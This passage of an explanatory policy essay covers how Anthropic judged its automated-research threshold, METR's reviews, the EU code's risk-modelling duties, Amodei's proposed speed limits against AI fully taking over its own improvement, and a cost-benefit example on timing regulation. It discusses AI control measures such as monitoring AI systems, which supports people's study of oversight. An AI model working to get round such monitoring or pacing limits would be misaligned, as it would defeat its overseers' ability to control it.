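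Anthropic has had to use judgment to rate the risk from automated research. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the company's full report, its best task-based tests for automated research had saturated. It kept its rating at "low", but with less conviction than before. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company's earlier report, from February 2026, did not adequately support its finding of very low risk.

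One version of Anthropic's threshold for automated research is an AI-driven doubling of pace, which doesn't depend on any single test. Cotra judged that the company had already reached it, but the August report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in question was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version's figures, though most of the researchers involved on both sides leaned towards "not yet".

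A gap between 1.97 and 2 is meaningless when different analyses of the same company's progress range from 1.1 to 2.9. The measure is also slow, because test scores reveal a faster trend only after the research behind it is over. In a stock-market filing in October, Anthropic warned that it might notice a significant acceleration only afterwards. A week later it added that this had happened before.

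On November 10, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. The day before, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. The policy allows both statements because it counts expected acceleration as well as observed acceleration. Counting expected acceleration is sensible when the measure lags, but it means that a rule meant to replace forecasting now depends partly on a forecast. Outsiders can't check that forecast because Anthropic has not published which models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects.

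Crossing the threshold doesn't stop development. Anthropic's plans for this stage include recording critical AI development work, watching staff and AI systems for security threats, testing alignment more thoroughly and reporting on progress. The policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, which Anthropic won't commit to adopting alone.

### What the EU requires

Providers of the most advanced models who sign the EU's code of practice agree to use both methods. They must model how a systemic risk could lead to harm, estimate the likelihood and severity of that harm, and decide in advance how much risk they will accept. They must also leave a safety margin for errors in their tests and safeguards.

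In the ransomware example, suppose the acceptable loss is $150 million a year. The middle result of $72 million and the average of $107 million are below that limit, but the upper end of the range, $224 million, is above it. The outcome therefore depends on the size of the margin, and a company that wants to release its model has a reason to prefer a small one.

The code calls for "state of the art" methods without defining them, and Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, find no consensus on what they are. Engineers have estimated the risk of nuclear accidents step by step since the 1970s, but they could list in advance most of the ways a reactor might fail, and nobody can do that for a general-purpose AI. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that companies have little guidance on how to present uncertainty, which may push them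 towards a single score. To enforce the duties, the European Commission has been able since August 2026 to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers, as The Next Web reported.

### Amodei's proposals

The United States has no equivalent federal law, but *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined one that November. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, rejects the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on what developers and governments do. That is a fair warning about any single probability of doom, since it assumes something about how people will respond.

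The proposed law would require risk assessments, outside testing and audits, and independent evaluators working inside AI companies. It would also set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and let the government pace development and block risky training. One possible limit is a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. Lawmakers could set this waiting period without estimating the probability of catastrophe, and it would give evaluators time to find what their standard tests missed. Someone would still have to decide what counts as "much stronger", and that gets harder as tests saturate.

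Anthropic has voluntarily started doing some of this. It delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for capabilities research. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company has also paused the general release of new advanced models. Amodei opposes stopping AI development altogether.

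As of early December, the proposals remain an outline. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) predicts more interest when Democrats take control of Congress in January, though President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation. Meanwhile, under a voluntary agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, six companies have promised to hire outside auditors by the end of December, according to Reuters.

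### How much evidence to wait for

All of these rules face the evidence dilemma that Bengio and colleagues describe, between acting too early and waiting too long. Narayanan and Kapoor ask that a policy help when the risk is negligible, and Englander replied that it should hold up when the risk is high. A small invented example shows why both conditions matter.

Suppose a government can afford one of two policies against a disaster that would cost $10 trillion. Better defences cost $1 billion, prevent $2 billion of ordinary crime and cut the chance of the disaster by 5%. Strict limits on AI cost $50 billion and cut the chance by half. The net benefits are:

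| Chance of the disaster | Better defences | Strict limits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $1 billion | −$49.5 billion |
| 2% | $11 billion | $50 billion |

Defences are worth buying in both rows of the table, which is Narayanan and Kapoor's point. But if the chance of disaster is 2%, a government that bought only defences would give up $39 billion of benefit, which is Englander's point. The limits become the better choice once the chance of disaster passes about 1.1%, and informed people disagree about whether it is that high.

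A government can put off the choice with a threshold rule. It could pay for defences now and pass a law whose strict limits take effect only if specified evidence appears. Someone who thinks the risk is tiny should expect the limits never to apply, and so has less reason to oppose the law.

This works only if the law is ready before the evidence arrives. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's walking tree, because they move so slowly. If passing a law takes two years and the length of task that AI can do doubles every four months, that length grows 64-fold before the law passes. A government that had trusted the forecasts of the virology result and planned to have its rule in place by 2030 would have been about five years late.
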